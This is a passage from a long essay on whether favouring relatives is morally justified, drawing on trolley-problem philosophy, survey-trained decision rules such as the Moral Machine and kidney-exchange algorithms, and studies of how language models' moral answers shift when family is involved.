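Anyone who rejects the preference for relatives because of its origins has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to the judgment that all lives count equally. Singer answers that natural selection did not give us that judgment. Concern for strangers merely as fellow humans would have brought our ancestors no advantage, and Hume thought that people have no passion such as the love of mankind. Singer therefore calls the thought that one death is a lesser tragedy than five a "rational intuition". He compares it to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe.

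Berker doubts that this intuition is free of evolutionary influence. Kahane argues that it wouldn't help much even if it were. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Somebody tells him that his yard isn't special, so if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting the grass in one yard is pointless, so is counting all of it. In the same way, if evolution gives us no reason to trust our concern for our own family, extending that concern to everybody cannot make it trustworthy.

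The comparison works only if impartial concern is an extension of family feeling. Singer could reply that we grasp the equal importance of persons directly, without starting from our children and working outwards. Turan's paper could support this reply. Turan borrows the philosopher Michael Huemer's distinction between concrete intuitions about cases, abstract intuitions about general principles, and mid-level intuitions in between. Turan argues that evolution could easily have shaped our reactions to incest or murder, but is less likely to have given us abstract principles, which have no clear link to reproduction.

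This defence also works for principles other than impartiality. Turan applies it to the principle that it is wrong to use people merely as a means, which often conflicts with saving the greatest number. A partialist could use it too. The claim that parents should put their own children first is mid-level and an obvious candidate for an evolutionary explanation. The claim that a valuable relationship gives each person in it reasons to care for the other is more abstract, and it applies to friends and adopted children, whose welfare does little to spread one's genes.

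Impartial theories also need to say what is good for people, and the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by natural selection. Kahane therefore doubts that a debunker could discard the preference for relatives and keep the rest of ordinary morality. He thinks evolutionary arguments undermine none of our beliefs about value, all of them, or only some, and if only some, those would probably include many of our most basic beliefs. In each case, evolution alone gives little reason to side with Singer against a partialist.

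### Königs's paradox applied to relatives

Königs offers a way to be sceptical of trolley intuitions without any claims about evolution. He treats the trolley problem as a paradox, a set of statements that each seem true but cannot all be. His version concerns trading one life for five in cases like the switch and in cases like the footbridge:

1. The trade is permissible in the switch cases.
2. The trade is impermissible in the footbridge cases.
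3. So its permissibility differs between the two sets of cases.
4. The two sets of cases do not differ in any morally relevant respect.
5. If they do not differ in any morally relevant respect, the trade is equally permissible in both.
6. So its permissibility is the same in both.

Statements 3 and 6 contradict each other. An optimistic solution rejects statement 4 by finding a morally relevant difference between the cases. This requires identifying the principle behind people's intuitions and showing that it is plausible in its own right. Königs thinks decades of failure make success unlikely. He is especially struck that most people refuse to push the man but accept dropping him through a trapdoor, because he cannot imagine a morally relevant difference between the two. His pessimistic solution is to give up statements 1 and 2 as evidence, which removes the support for statement 3. On this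 solution, we should settle such questions using more general judgments, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more.

We can build a similar set of statements about relatives by comparing two switch cases, one with a stranger on the side track and one with the decider's sister. Many people judge that the decider should divert the trolley onto the stranger but not onto the sister. Anyone who makes both judgments and also thinks the cases are morally alike faces the same contradiction, but a partialist avoids it because she does not accept that they are alike.

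Kinship is also a better candidate for an optimistic solution than the difference between pushing someone and dropping them through a trapdoor. We know roughly what people are responding to, and many people who have never heard of trolley problems find it plausible that family members have special duties to each other.

If we follow Königs's advice anyway and set the case intuitions aside, our general judgments about kinship conflict with each other. Most people accept that every human life is equally valuable, and most also accept that parents may, and often must, put their own children first. The advice works well for hair colour because nobody holds a general principle that hair colour matters morally, but it cannot resolve a conflict between two principles that people hold equally firmly.

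Königs considers an objection that bears on this conflict, which is that general judgments may be only condensed intuitions about cases, so relying on them would bring the unreliable intuitions back in. He replies that trolley cases would make up a tiny fraction of the cases involved. The same reply supports the general judgment in favour of family. If that judgment condenses anything, it condenses intuitions about countless ordinary situations, such as sitting up with a sick child or taking in a brother who has lost his home, and doubts about trolley cases do not undermine those intuitions.

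### Relationships as reasons

Williams gave the best-known defence of partiality in his 1976 essay *Persons, Character and Morality*. He imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might justify the man's choice to save her on the ground that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams replied that a husband who needed this justification before acting would have "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he would save her simply because she was his wife. Williams also made the broader claim that deep attachments give people a reason to go on living at all, so a morality that required impartial approval before people could act on any attachment would ask too much.

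Impartial philosophers reply that what should go through the husband's mind is a separate question from what makes his action right. In 1984, the American philosopher Peter Railton described a man who helps his wife out of love, without calculating, but who would change how he lives if he found that it did more harm than good overall. Such a man doesn't have the extra thought at the waterside. Williams's example is therefore good evidence against constant calculation, but weaker evidence that attachments justify anything by themselves.

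Samuel Scheffler, in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), argues more directly that they do. His reasoning can be put in three steps:

1. People have good reason to value some of their relationships for their own sake, and not only for what they get out of them.
2. Valuing a relationship in this way partly consists in seeing it as a reason to attend to the other person's needs more than to a stranger's.
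3. So people have good reason to see some of their relationships as giving them special responsibilities.

The second step is persuasive. If a woman said that she treasured her friendship with Ann but saw no more reason to help Ann than to help anybody else, we would wonder what she meant by friendship. The first step needs a limit, because people also value ties that don't justify favouring anyone. A racist may treasure belonging to his race and see it as a reason to favour its other members.

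In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that a relationship can be a reason for love. If a man loved his wife only for her wit and kindness, he would have reason to transfer his love to anyone wittier and kinder. Their life together explains why he doesn't. In later work, Kolodny tries to say which relationships qualify. He suggests that a shared history matters because the encounters in it, such as giving and receiving help, matter too. Having the same skin colour involves no encounters, so the racist's tie to others of his race doesn't qualify. Friendship easily does, but family ties are harder to explain this way, since a parent seems to have duties to a newborn despite having hardly any history with the child.

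Simon Keller argues in *Partiality* (2013) that a father who runs to his injured daughter is responding to her, not to the value of their relationship. On his view, the daughter's own value gives the father his reason, and the relationship makes him the one who must respond to it in a special way. This fits the experience of caring for someone, and it explains how a father can favour his daughter without thinking her more valuable than other children. But it does not explain why a relationship should have this effect, which is the question Scheffler and Kolodny were trying to answer.

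### An adopted daughter and an unknown half-brother

None of these accounts mentions the coefficient of relatedness (r), so it helps to ask what they imply when genetic relatedness and personal relationships don't match. Suppose the lone target is either a daughter the decider adopted at birth or a half-brother the decider has just discovered through a DNA test. Only the half-brother counts as a relative when measured by r.

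| Philosopher | What gives the decider a special reason | Adopted daughter | Unknown half-brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | An attachment that gives the decider's life meaning | Yes | No, unless the decider comes to care about him |
| Scheffler | A relationship that the decider has good reason to value | Yes | Only if a bare biological tie is worth valuing |
| Kolodny | A relationship of the right kind, usually with a shared history | Yes | Doubtful, because they have no history |
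| Keller | The person's own value, which a relationship makes the decider's special concern | Yes | Doubtful, because they have hardly any relationship |

The entries follow from each philosopher's general position. All four support protecting the adopted daughter as much as a biological one. If a DNA test showed that a hospital had sent the wrong baby home ten years ago, the parents' reasons to protect the child they had raised would be no weaker.

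Some philosophers think biological ties matter in their own right. In *Family History* (2005), David Velleman argues that knowing one's biological relatives helps people understand who they are. This could be a good reason to look for the half-brother and get to know him, but it is much less clearly a reason to let five strangers die for him.

Social expectations might also justify favouring kin. Where people count on their cousins in a crisis, a man who abandons a cousin he has never met may be breaking an arrangement he benefits from. But this reason comes from the arrangement, so it would apply equally to cousins by adoption.

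Partialism therefore justifies only some of the choices people made in the experiments. It supports the students' choices to protect their partners and friends, though they were not genetically related to them. It gives less support to protecting a cousin simply for being a cousin, and none to protecting people more as their genetic relatedness (r) increases.

### Letting five people die

Williams's husband chooses between one life and another, so a slight preference for his wife would settle the matter. At the switch, sparing a sister costs five lives. To see how much partiality this takes, suppose that the decider counts her sister's life as equal to *m* strangers' lives. She should then leave the switch alone if:

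m > 5

With an *m* of 2, she would save her sister before a stranger, but she would still divert the trolley onto her sister to save five people. So someone can believe in partiality without being committed to sparing a relative in the switch case. None of the four philosophers gives a value for *m*.

A high value of *m* also gives a result that hardly anyone would defend when the sister is on the main track and the five strangers are on the side track. If *m* is 6, the decider should turn the trolley onto the five. In 1984, Shelly Kagan made a similar objection to an earlier proposal by Scheffler, which allowed people to give extra weight to their own interests. Kagan argued that the proposal would permit people to harm others for their own benefit, as well as to refuse to make sacrifices for them.

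A partialist can avoid this by applying the extra weight only when the decider fails to save people, not when she kills them. This draws on Foot's view that duties not to injure are stricter than duties to help. A bystander who leaves the switch alone to spare her sister kills nobody, whereas one who turns the trolley away from her sister kills five.

But this defence makes kinship less important than it first seemed. If a bystander is permitted but not required to turn the trolley, as Thomson's original view allows, she may refuse even if the one person at risk is a stranger. If that person is her sister, she only has a better reason to refuse. Kinship changes what she may do only if she would have a duty to turn the trolley onto a stranger, as Singer's reasoning implies. In that case, the partialist has to argue that a sister can outweigh five strangers.

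Foot's tram driver is even harder to defend if he spares his sister, because he then kills five people instead of one. A self-driving car is arguably more like the driver than the bystander, which is one reason a human bystander's permission might not extend to a machine.

The five have families too. The father of one of them has as strong a reason to want the lever pulled as the decider has for not pulling it. Her reason still stands, because agent-relative reasons can support opposite choices for different people, but she cannot expect him to accept that her sister matters more.

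Partiality is easier to defend when strangers lose less. A parent has a strong defence on all four accounts when she pays for her son's music lessons with money that could have gone to charity, or pulls him from the water before another child. The philosophers leave a wide gap between these cases and the switch, and the view that partiality justifies letting five die needs much more support than the view that it justifies ordinary favouritism.

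### Sorting the features

We can sort the features that affect people's judgments by asking two questions. Does changing only that feature give the decider a reason to choose differently? Does the answer stay the same when someone else takes the lever? If a feature matters for the first decider but not for the second, it matters only because of the first decider's relationships.

| Status | Features |
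|---|---|
| Irrelevant for every decider | Hair colour, a name that suggests race, the order of the cases, the language of the question, an unrelated smell |
| Relevant only through the decider's own relationships | Being the decider's child, sibling, partner or close friend, whether or not they share genes |
| Disputed | Age, whether the decider intends the death or only foresees it, whether the decider kills or lets die |

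Someone who rejects all partiality would move the middle row into the top one. Shared genes without any relationship are already close to the top row, although philosophers who value biological ties for their own sake would call them disputed.

Unlike kinship to the decider, a person's age stays the same when somebody else takes the lever. If a two-year-old's life should count for more than a 70-year-old's, it should count for more whoever decides. Königs lists age among the features on which ethicists disagree. One side can point out that the child would lose far more years of life, and the other that people have an equal claim not to be killed, however long they have left. People at the farmers' market strongly favoured the two-year-old, without having to say which of these principles they accepted.

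## How human choices become a machine's rule

Engineers can write a machine's moral rule by hand or have a computer learn one from people's answers to dilemmas. The second method lets engineers avoid settling disputes such as the one over partiality. But people's answers depend on morally irrelevant features as well as relevant ones, and either can end up in the rule.

### The general plan

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes how this kind of learning could work. Researchers draw on philosophy and psychology to list the features that might matter, then ask people to judge many dilemmas. A computer fits a choice model, which gives each feature a weight and predicts which option people will choose. Because people disagree, the researchers also need a way to combine their judgments into one decision for the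 machine to act on, such as letting models of different people's values vote.

An irrelevant feature can enter the rule, or drop out of it, at every step.

| Step | The feature gets in if | The feature drops out if |
|---|---|---|
| Collect judgments | The questions mention it or bring it to mind | Nothing in the questions suggests it |
| Describe each case | The designers put it on their list | Nothing on the list carries information about it |
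| Fit a choice model | It helps to predict the answers | It makes no difference to the answers |
| Combine people | Most people lean the same way | People lean in opposite directions and cancel out |
| Act | It tips the balance, even slightly | Other features outweigh it |

The description can also lose features that matter. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a runaway train that will kill one person, or a different person if somebody diverts it. A standard diagram from game theory lists the actions and their results, so the two choices look identical. Many people think it is worse to divert the train than to leave it alone, and a computer could learn this only if the designers labelled one action as passive.

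Conitzer and colleagues thought a machine should copy the effects of wording and order on people's judgments if it is meant to predict those judgments, but perhaps not if it is meant to judge coherently.

### Forty million decisions about a self-driving car

The largest collection of such judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car that was about to kill one of two groups, depending on whether it swerved, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

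The site drew its victims from 20 types of character, including a girl, an old man, a male executive, a homeless person and a dog. Dilemmas came in sessions of 13. One was completely random, and two focused on each of six contrasts: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The random variation let the researchers estimate the separate effect of each of these nine factors.

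The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. On average across the other features, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also had weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over the homeless. The researchers included sex, fitness and status because they wanted to measure their influence, which is a good reason to include them in a survey but doesn't justify using them in a car's decision rules.

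Awad and colleagues did not vary whether any of the characters were relatives or spouses of the person answering. They noted that their earlier work had not found a strong effect of such relationships. This is surprising given the large effects in trolley experiments, but Moral Machine respondents said what a car should do, whereas the shoppers at the farmers' market said what they themselves would do to their own cousin. A rule learned from the Moral Machine data has no weight for kinship because nobody asked about it, and we can't tell whether respondents would have wanted one.

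The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues say they probably resemble the tech-savvy people most interested in driverless cars. Later researchers sometimes narrow the sample further. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses only people who gave between 100 and 500 answers, which means each had played at least eight sessions.

### Why an accurate model values people unequally

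*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) fits several choice models to about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each model adds up the values of the characters on each side and subtracts the right total from the left. It then converts the difference into a probability as the logistic regression for the farmers' market does, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and 1 gives 73%.

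The models differ in how much freedom the computer has to set the values.

| Model | What the computer can adjust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | One value for every character | 57.1% |
| Animals and people | One value for humans and one for animals | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | A separate value for each of the 20 characters | 73.2% |
| Expanded | The same, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
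| Neural network | Any pattern in the same information | 77.4% |

The largest improvement, 10 points, came from letting the model assign different values to different humans (and to different animals). An engineer who picks the most accurate model, using the usual measure of success, will therefore reject the ones that value all people equally, even if nobody is in favour of valuing executives above the homeless.

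The neural network also found patterns that nobody had programmed. When an old woman was crossing legally and a girl illegally, and the car had to swerve to save the girl, people saved the woman only 34% of the time. The expanded model predicted 64%, because it gave too much weight to the girl's illegal crossing and the need to swerve. The neural network predicted 32%. It had apparently learned that people largely ignore traffic signals when choosing between old and young, though its inputs had no "age" feature, only character types. When Agrawal and colleagues added the site's six contrasts to the simpler model by hand, its accuracy rose to 77.1%.

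### Averaging 1.3 million voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used Moral Machine data to build a system that makes decisions, rather than only predicting people's answers. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, whom they called voters, and described each outcome with 23 features. These were the number of each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether the victims were passengers, and whether they were crossing legally.

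The computer first learned a set of weights for each voter. If β is a voter's list of weights and x and z are the feature lists of two outcomes, the chance that the voter prefers x is:

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

The expression in brackets is the difference between the outcomes on each feature. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results. Φ turns the total into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 1 gives 84%.

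A car in an emergency has no time to run over a million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged all the voters' weights in advance. The car would use the average weights to score each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest score. They intended this only for cases where the car had no technical solution and the law did not settle the matter. They also proved that most common voting rules would select the same winner once a single averaged model represents the voters. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of a winner, including one based on majority preference.

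The averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten, so averaging loses little compared with a full vote. These figures don't measure whether the individual models were right about their voters, which is doubtful because the computer had to estimate 23 weights from only about 14 answers per voter. In a simulation with ten features, even 30 answers per voter produced the correct winner only 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise to cancel out when they combined the voters.

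Averaging removes features on which people disagree evenly. Suppose three voters give weights of +0.6, −0.5 and +0.05 to sparing a woman instead of a man. The average is 0.05, so the opposing views nearly cancel. Under the formula, a voter with that average weight would spare the woman 52% of the time if everything else were equal. But the car always chooses the higher score, so it would spare her every time. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves asked whether gender and profession should help determine who lives.

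### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Kidney exchanges already use algorithms to make life-and-death decisions. A patient who has a willing but incompatible donor can swap donors with another patient in the same position, and software searches for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney. Several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used survey answers to choose among them.

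The researchers began by asking 100 people to name four attributes of patients that a policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age ranked first, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, though the question had given age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Most participants did not consider race acceptable, so the researchers left it out of the next survey. The Moral Machine's design does not include this step of asking people which features *should* count before measuring which ones affect their choices.

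Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients, two at a time, in all 28 possible pairs. Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches. If patients i and j have scores p_i and p_j, the chance that a respondent chooses i is:

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Score |
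|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | No | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Yes | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | No | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | No | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Yes | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Yes | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | No | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Yes | 0.003 |

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then looks for the set of that size with the highest total score. The researchers did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants in a given round because nobody had answered questions about choosing between, for example, two young patients and three old ones.

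In 20 simulations of five years each, the original algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The adapted one matched about the same share overall, but matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. Other patients usually found a kidney under either algorithm.

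Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the order the same. The results barely changed, so it hardly mattered how strongly respondents preferred one patient to another. For example, the original scores imply that about 60% of respondents would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker when neither has had cancer (0.103 / 0.173). If two sets of swaps differ only in which of these patients gets a kidney, the algorithm always chooses the set that includes the younger patient.

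The researchers called their work a proof of concept and did not recommend using these scores in a real exchange. They thought patients, donors and hospital staff should help set any real priorities, with expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose cancer is in remission.

### Which mistakes wash out

Conitzer and colleagues suggested that a machine might make better moral judgments than any individual, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". This is true of some mistakes. Suppose a question has a right answer and each person has an independent 60% chance of giving it. A majority of 101 people will then be right about 98% of the time. But if something misleads everybody in the same direction, so that each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more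 people will make it wrong even more often.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, describe a Moral Machine dilemma in which over 99% of 649 responses sent the car into four people instead of a dog and three cats. Models trained on the whole dataset predicted the opposite, and Agrawal and colleagues reasonably treated the odd result as noise. A model can correct strange answers like these because millions of other answers contradict them, but the data contain no such evidence against the preference for the young.

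The farmers' market results show what happens to a shared tendency. Suppose that an engineer turned them into a rule by majority vote.

| Relatedness of the lone target (r) | Would flip the switch | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | Flip |
| 0.125 | 51.8% | Flip |
| 0.25 | 47.4% | Do not flip |
| 0.5 | 34.3% | Do not flip |

People's willingness to flip the switch fell gradually, but the rule changes from always to never between a cousin and a half-sibling, where the difference was only 4.4 points. The vote keeps the preference for relatives but discards the disagreement, including the views of the third of people who would have sacrificed a parent, child or full sibling. A machine could instead flip the switch at random in the same proportions as the shoppers. That would avoid the abrupt change, but it would still treat relatives differently from strangers.

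The position of the cut is also uncertain. With about 160 people in each group, the standard error of a percentage near 50 is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 160) ≈ 0.04, or 4 points

Both middle figures are within one standard error of 50%. Even if they were exactly right for the whole population, the rule's cutoff would fall in the same place in only about half of repeat experiments of the same size. In the others, the rule might spare cousins too, sacrifice half-siblings, or even do both.

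Whether favouritism towards relatives cancels out depends on how the designers describe the case. Imagine that 10,000 people in a town vote on diverting a trolley onto Ann, who has 50 relatives among them. If 77.4% of the others vote to divert it and none of her relatives do, 77.0% of the town still votes to divert it. Each family's favouritism has almost no effect because different families favour different people. But if the survey asks everyone about "your cousin", the computer records 10,000 different cousins under one feature, and the favouritism adds up.

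### Answers that change from day to day

All three systems treat a person's answer as a settled preference. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. Some pairs appeared in every session, with the details in a different order. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals hardly ever changed their minds. On controversial pairs, about 10 to 18% of a person's answers differed from the one they usually gave. Boerstler and colleagues also cite Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who found that 8 to 20% of participants reversed their judgment in sacrificial dilemmas.

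*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons. On average, people changed their answer to the same question about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when some features favored one patient and some favored the other.

If these changes were purely random, they would do little harm to a majority vote. Suppose that a share s of people have a settled preference for flipping the switch, and that each answer has a chance e of coming out the wrong way round. The survey will then find:

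observed share = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

If e were 15%, the observed 51.8% for a cousin would correspond to a true share of 52.6%, and the observed 47.4% for a half-sibling to 46.3%. Random error moves both figures towards 50% but cannot move either past it. It does make the cutoff harder to locate, because it reduces the true difference of 6.3 points to 4.4.

The changes Keswani and colleagues observed were linked to how difficult a person found the question and how many features that person considered, so they were not purely random. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about or because they were tired. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Depending on the method, the computer's predictions were wrong 5 to 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and fitted models were both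 unstable than for people whose answers and fitted models were both stable.

Keswani and colleagues ask which preference a machine should follow when a person's answers change. That depends on why the answers changed, which a record of choices rarely shows. An engineer who surveys people only once also cannot know who would have answered differently the next day.

### One case at a time

The format of the question can create another shared error. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine's trolley-style choices made people appear to want unequal treatment. A visitor who sees a man on one side and a woman on the other has to pick one, even if she thinks sex shouldn't matter. In studies with a revised format, they found that people wanted cars to treat different lives equally.

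Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, explain mathematically how such wishes get lost. Equal treatment depends on how a rule's decisions in different cases relate to one another, so no single choice between a man and a woman can express it. Flanigan and Si prove that the usual methods can entirely erase some preferences of this kind, however many comparisons a person makes.

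Someone may want a rule to save as many people as possible and also to protect her immediate family. If her mother is on one track and a thousand people are on the other, she may have no settled answer, but a survey that forces her to choose will still record a clear preference. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions a computer needed to learn their preferences accurately. In the switch case, this option could distinguish people who firmly believe in sparing a sister from those who are torn.

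Information missing from the survey causes a related problem. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a choice model for distributing humanitarian aid, draws on a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when answers depend on something the computer cannot observe, the Bradley-Terry method produces the equivalent of a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each rival it beats. If a question mentions only "a man" and some respondents picture their brother, the computer blends their answers with everyone else's and may learn a value for "a man" that fits neither group.

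One recent response is to show people what a computer system has inferred about them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 participants. One version of the system puts its main inferences into plain language and lets each person affirm or remove them. With a method like this, someone who had spared her cousin in a survey could say whether she wanted a machine to follow that preference.

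## What language models do when a relative is involved

The Moral Machine models and the kidney algorithm learned from surveys, and their designers chose which features to record. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from ordinary text, without a list of features. People now ask these programs for moral advice, so researchers have begun testing them on dilemmas that replace a stranger with a sister or a best friend. The models' answers usually shift in favour of the person who is close, but how much they shift depends heavily on the role the question gives the model.

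### Text, ratings and instructions

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next word in a text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that these programs tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training data. Novels, news stories and advice columns are full of people who put their families first, so a model can learn to continue a story by having a character do the same.

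Developers then train the model further, often using people's ratings of its answers. If the raters prefer answers that recognize a duty to one's mother, the model will produce more of them. This training can change moral answers. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with and without the extra training and finds that the training was the likely source of two biases unrelated to kinship.

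A model can also favour relatives because somebody tells it to. In the simulation *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), language models play prehistoric hunter-gatherers, and the instructions for one type of character include the line "You are only moral about your kin". If such a character robs a stranger to feed its children, the model is following its instructions, so the robbery is not evidence of what the model would do without them.

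### Replacing strangers with "your family"

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on closeness, which covers 22 models. The experiment starts from an existing set of dilemmas in which a person can help somebody only by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model must choose between "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader".

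Sauter and Schirmer used another language model, GPT-4o, to write new versions of these dilemmas and then checked them by hand. In 178 of them, someone close replaces the stranger; for example, "a group of hostages" becomes "your family". Other versions spell out the good consequences of breaking the rule (269 dilemmas) or describe the victims' suffering vividly (138).

Each model answered every version 60 times. The researchers used three ways of asking the question, put the two options in both orders, and repeated each combination ten times. They then calculated the shift:

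shift = P(break the rule, new version) − P(break the rule, original version)

If a model chose to kill the gang leader in 18 of 60 answers when the hostages were strangers and in 24 of 60 when they were "your family", the rate would rise from 30% to 40%, a shift of 10 percentage points.

Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Closeness had the smallest average effect of the three changes. The table compares the models' averages with a survey of 132 people about 20 dilemmas. The models' averages come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three new versions.

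| Change to the dilemma | Average shift, 22 models | Average shift, people |
|---|---|---|
| Good consequences spelled out | 10 points | 8.3 points |
| Suffering described vividly | 6 points | 10.5 points |
| Someone close instead of a stranger | 5 points | 12.2 points |

Closeness affected people's answers most, whereas most models responded more to consequences. The true order for people could be the reverse, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (5 to 19 points for closeness, 4 to 13 for consequences). Sauter and Schirmer also told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have increased the effect of family.

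The effect of closeness varied between models. It shifted the answers of the 11 smallest models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, by only 3 points on average. It shifted the answers of the two largest models of known size, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by 11 points. The effect also varied with the rule at stake. In the 49 dilemmas about killing, which are the closest to trolley problems, the average shift was 4 points.

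In most of these dilemmas, a model has to do something forbidden to help the relative, whereas at the switch it can protect a relative on the side track by doing nothing. We therefore can't infer directly from a model's willingness to break a rule for its "family" whether it would refuse to pull the lever.

Sauter and Schirmer also showed that they could turn the effect up or down inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the numbers inside the network as it read the stranger and family versions, and took a weighted average of the differences. They then added or subtracted a multiple, *a*, of this average while the model answered 32 new dilemmas. The results roughly followed a line:

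shift = 0.058 + 0.017*a*

The shift disappears when *a* is about −3.4. The model therefore has an internal signal that distinguishes the two versions and affects its answers. But the signal could stand for "family", "your", or both, since the two usually changed together.

### Agreeing on the basic cases but not on the shifts

Sauter and Schirmer found that models that agreed with people about strangers often didn't change their answers on the same dilemmas as people when a relative was involved. To measure agreement on the original dilemmas, they sorted answers into "break the rule", "keep the rule" and "ambiguous", and counted how often a model fell into the same group as the people surveyed. To compare the changes, they used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the dilemmas where people's answers changed most are also those where the model's changed most, and about 0 if there is no connection.

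| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Correlation of shifts for closeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.03 |
| Qwen2-7B | 35% | 0.47 |

A model can match people's answers to a dilemma about strangers without matching how much those answers change when a relative is involved. Suppose that 40% of people and 40% of a model's answers favour killing the gang leader to save strangers. If the hostages become "your family", the figure for people might rise to 60% while the model's stays at 40%. A test that uses only strangers cannot detect this difference in how much family affects the answers.

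Some of the mismatch is probably noise. Each of the 132 people saw one of four versions of a dilemma, so about 33 people answered each version. The standard error of the human shift in a single dilemma can therefore be as high as:

√(0.25/33 + 0.25/33) ≈ 0.12, or 12 points

This is as large as the average effect of closeness. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation also has to reach about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero. Of the 22 models, only Qwen2-7B reaches this for closeness, and we would expect about one to do so by chance.

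Across all 22 models, agreement on the original dilemmas correlates with agreement on the closeness shifts at about 0.34, so the two may be weakly connected. The experiment supports the conclusion that agreement on basic cases is a poor guide to agreement about relatives, but it is too small to show that the two are independent.

### What is right, what people do and what the model chooses

In the human experiments, people's predictions of their own behaviour favoured relatives more than their moral judgments did. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) looks for a similar gap in six language models. In each story, someone witnesses a crime, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member of the witness. The crime is assault, fraud or burglary, at one of four levels of seriousness. The model then answers one of three questions:

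- Is it right to report it?
- Do people report it?
- Do you report it?

The 1,296 prompts cover every combination of crime, seriousness, closeness and question, with several wordings of each. Under all three questions, the models favoured reporting less often as the culprit became closer to the witness, and more often as the crime became more serious. But closeness had only a small effect when the question was about what is right. The models called reporting right more than 90% of the time on average and said they would report at a similar rate. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and these predictions depended much more on closeness.

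When asked about a witness whose best friend was breaking into a house to steal valuables, o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act. When asked whether people do report in that situation, it answered no and gave loyalty as the reason.

This prediction fits Lee and Holyoak's finding that people are reluctant to report a brother. The models had evidently learned that people protect their families, but the models' own choices followed their moral judgments rather than their predictions about people.

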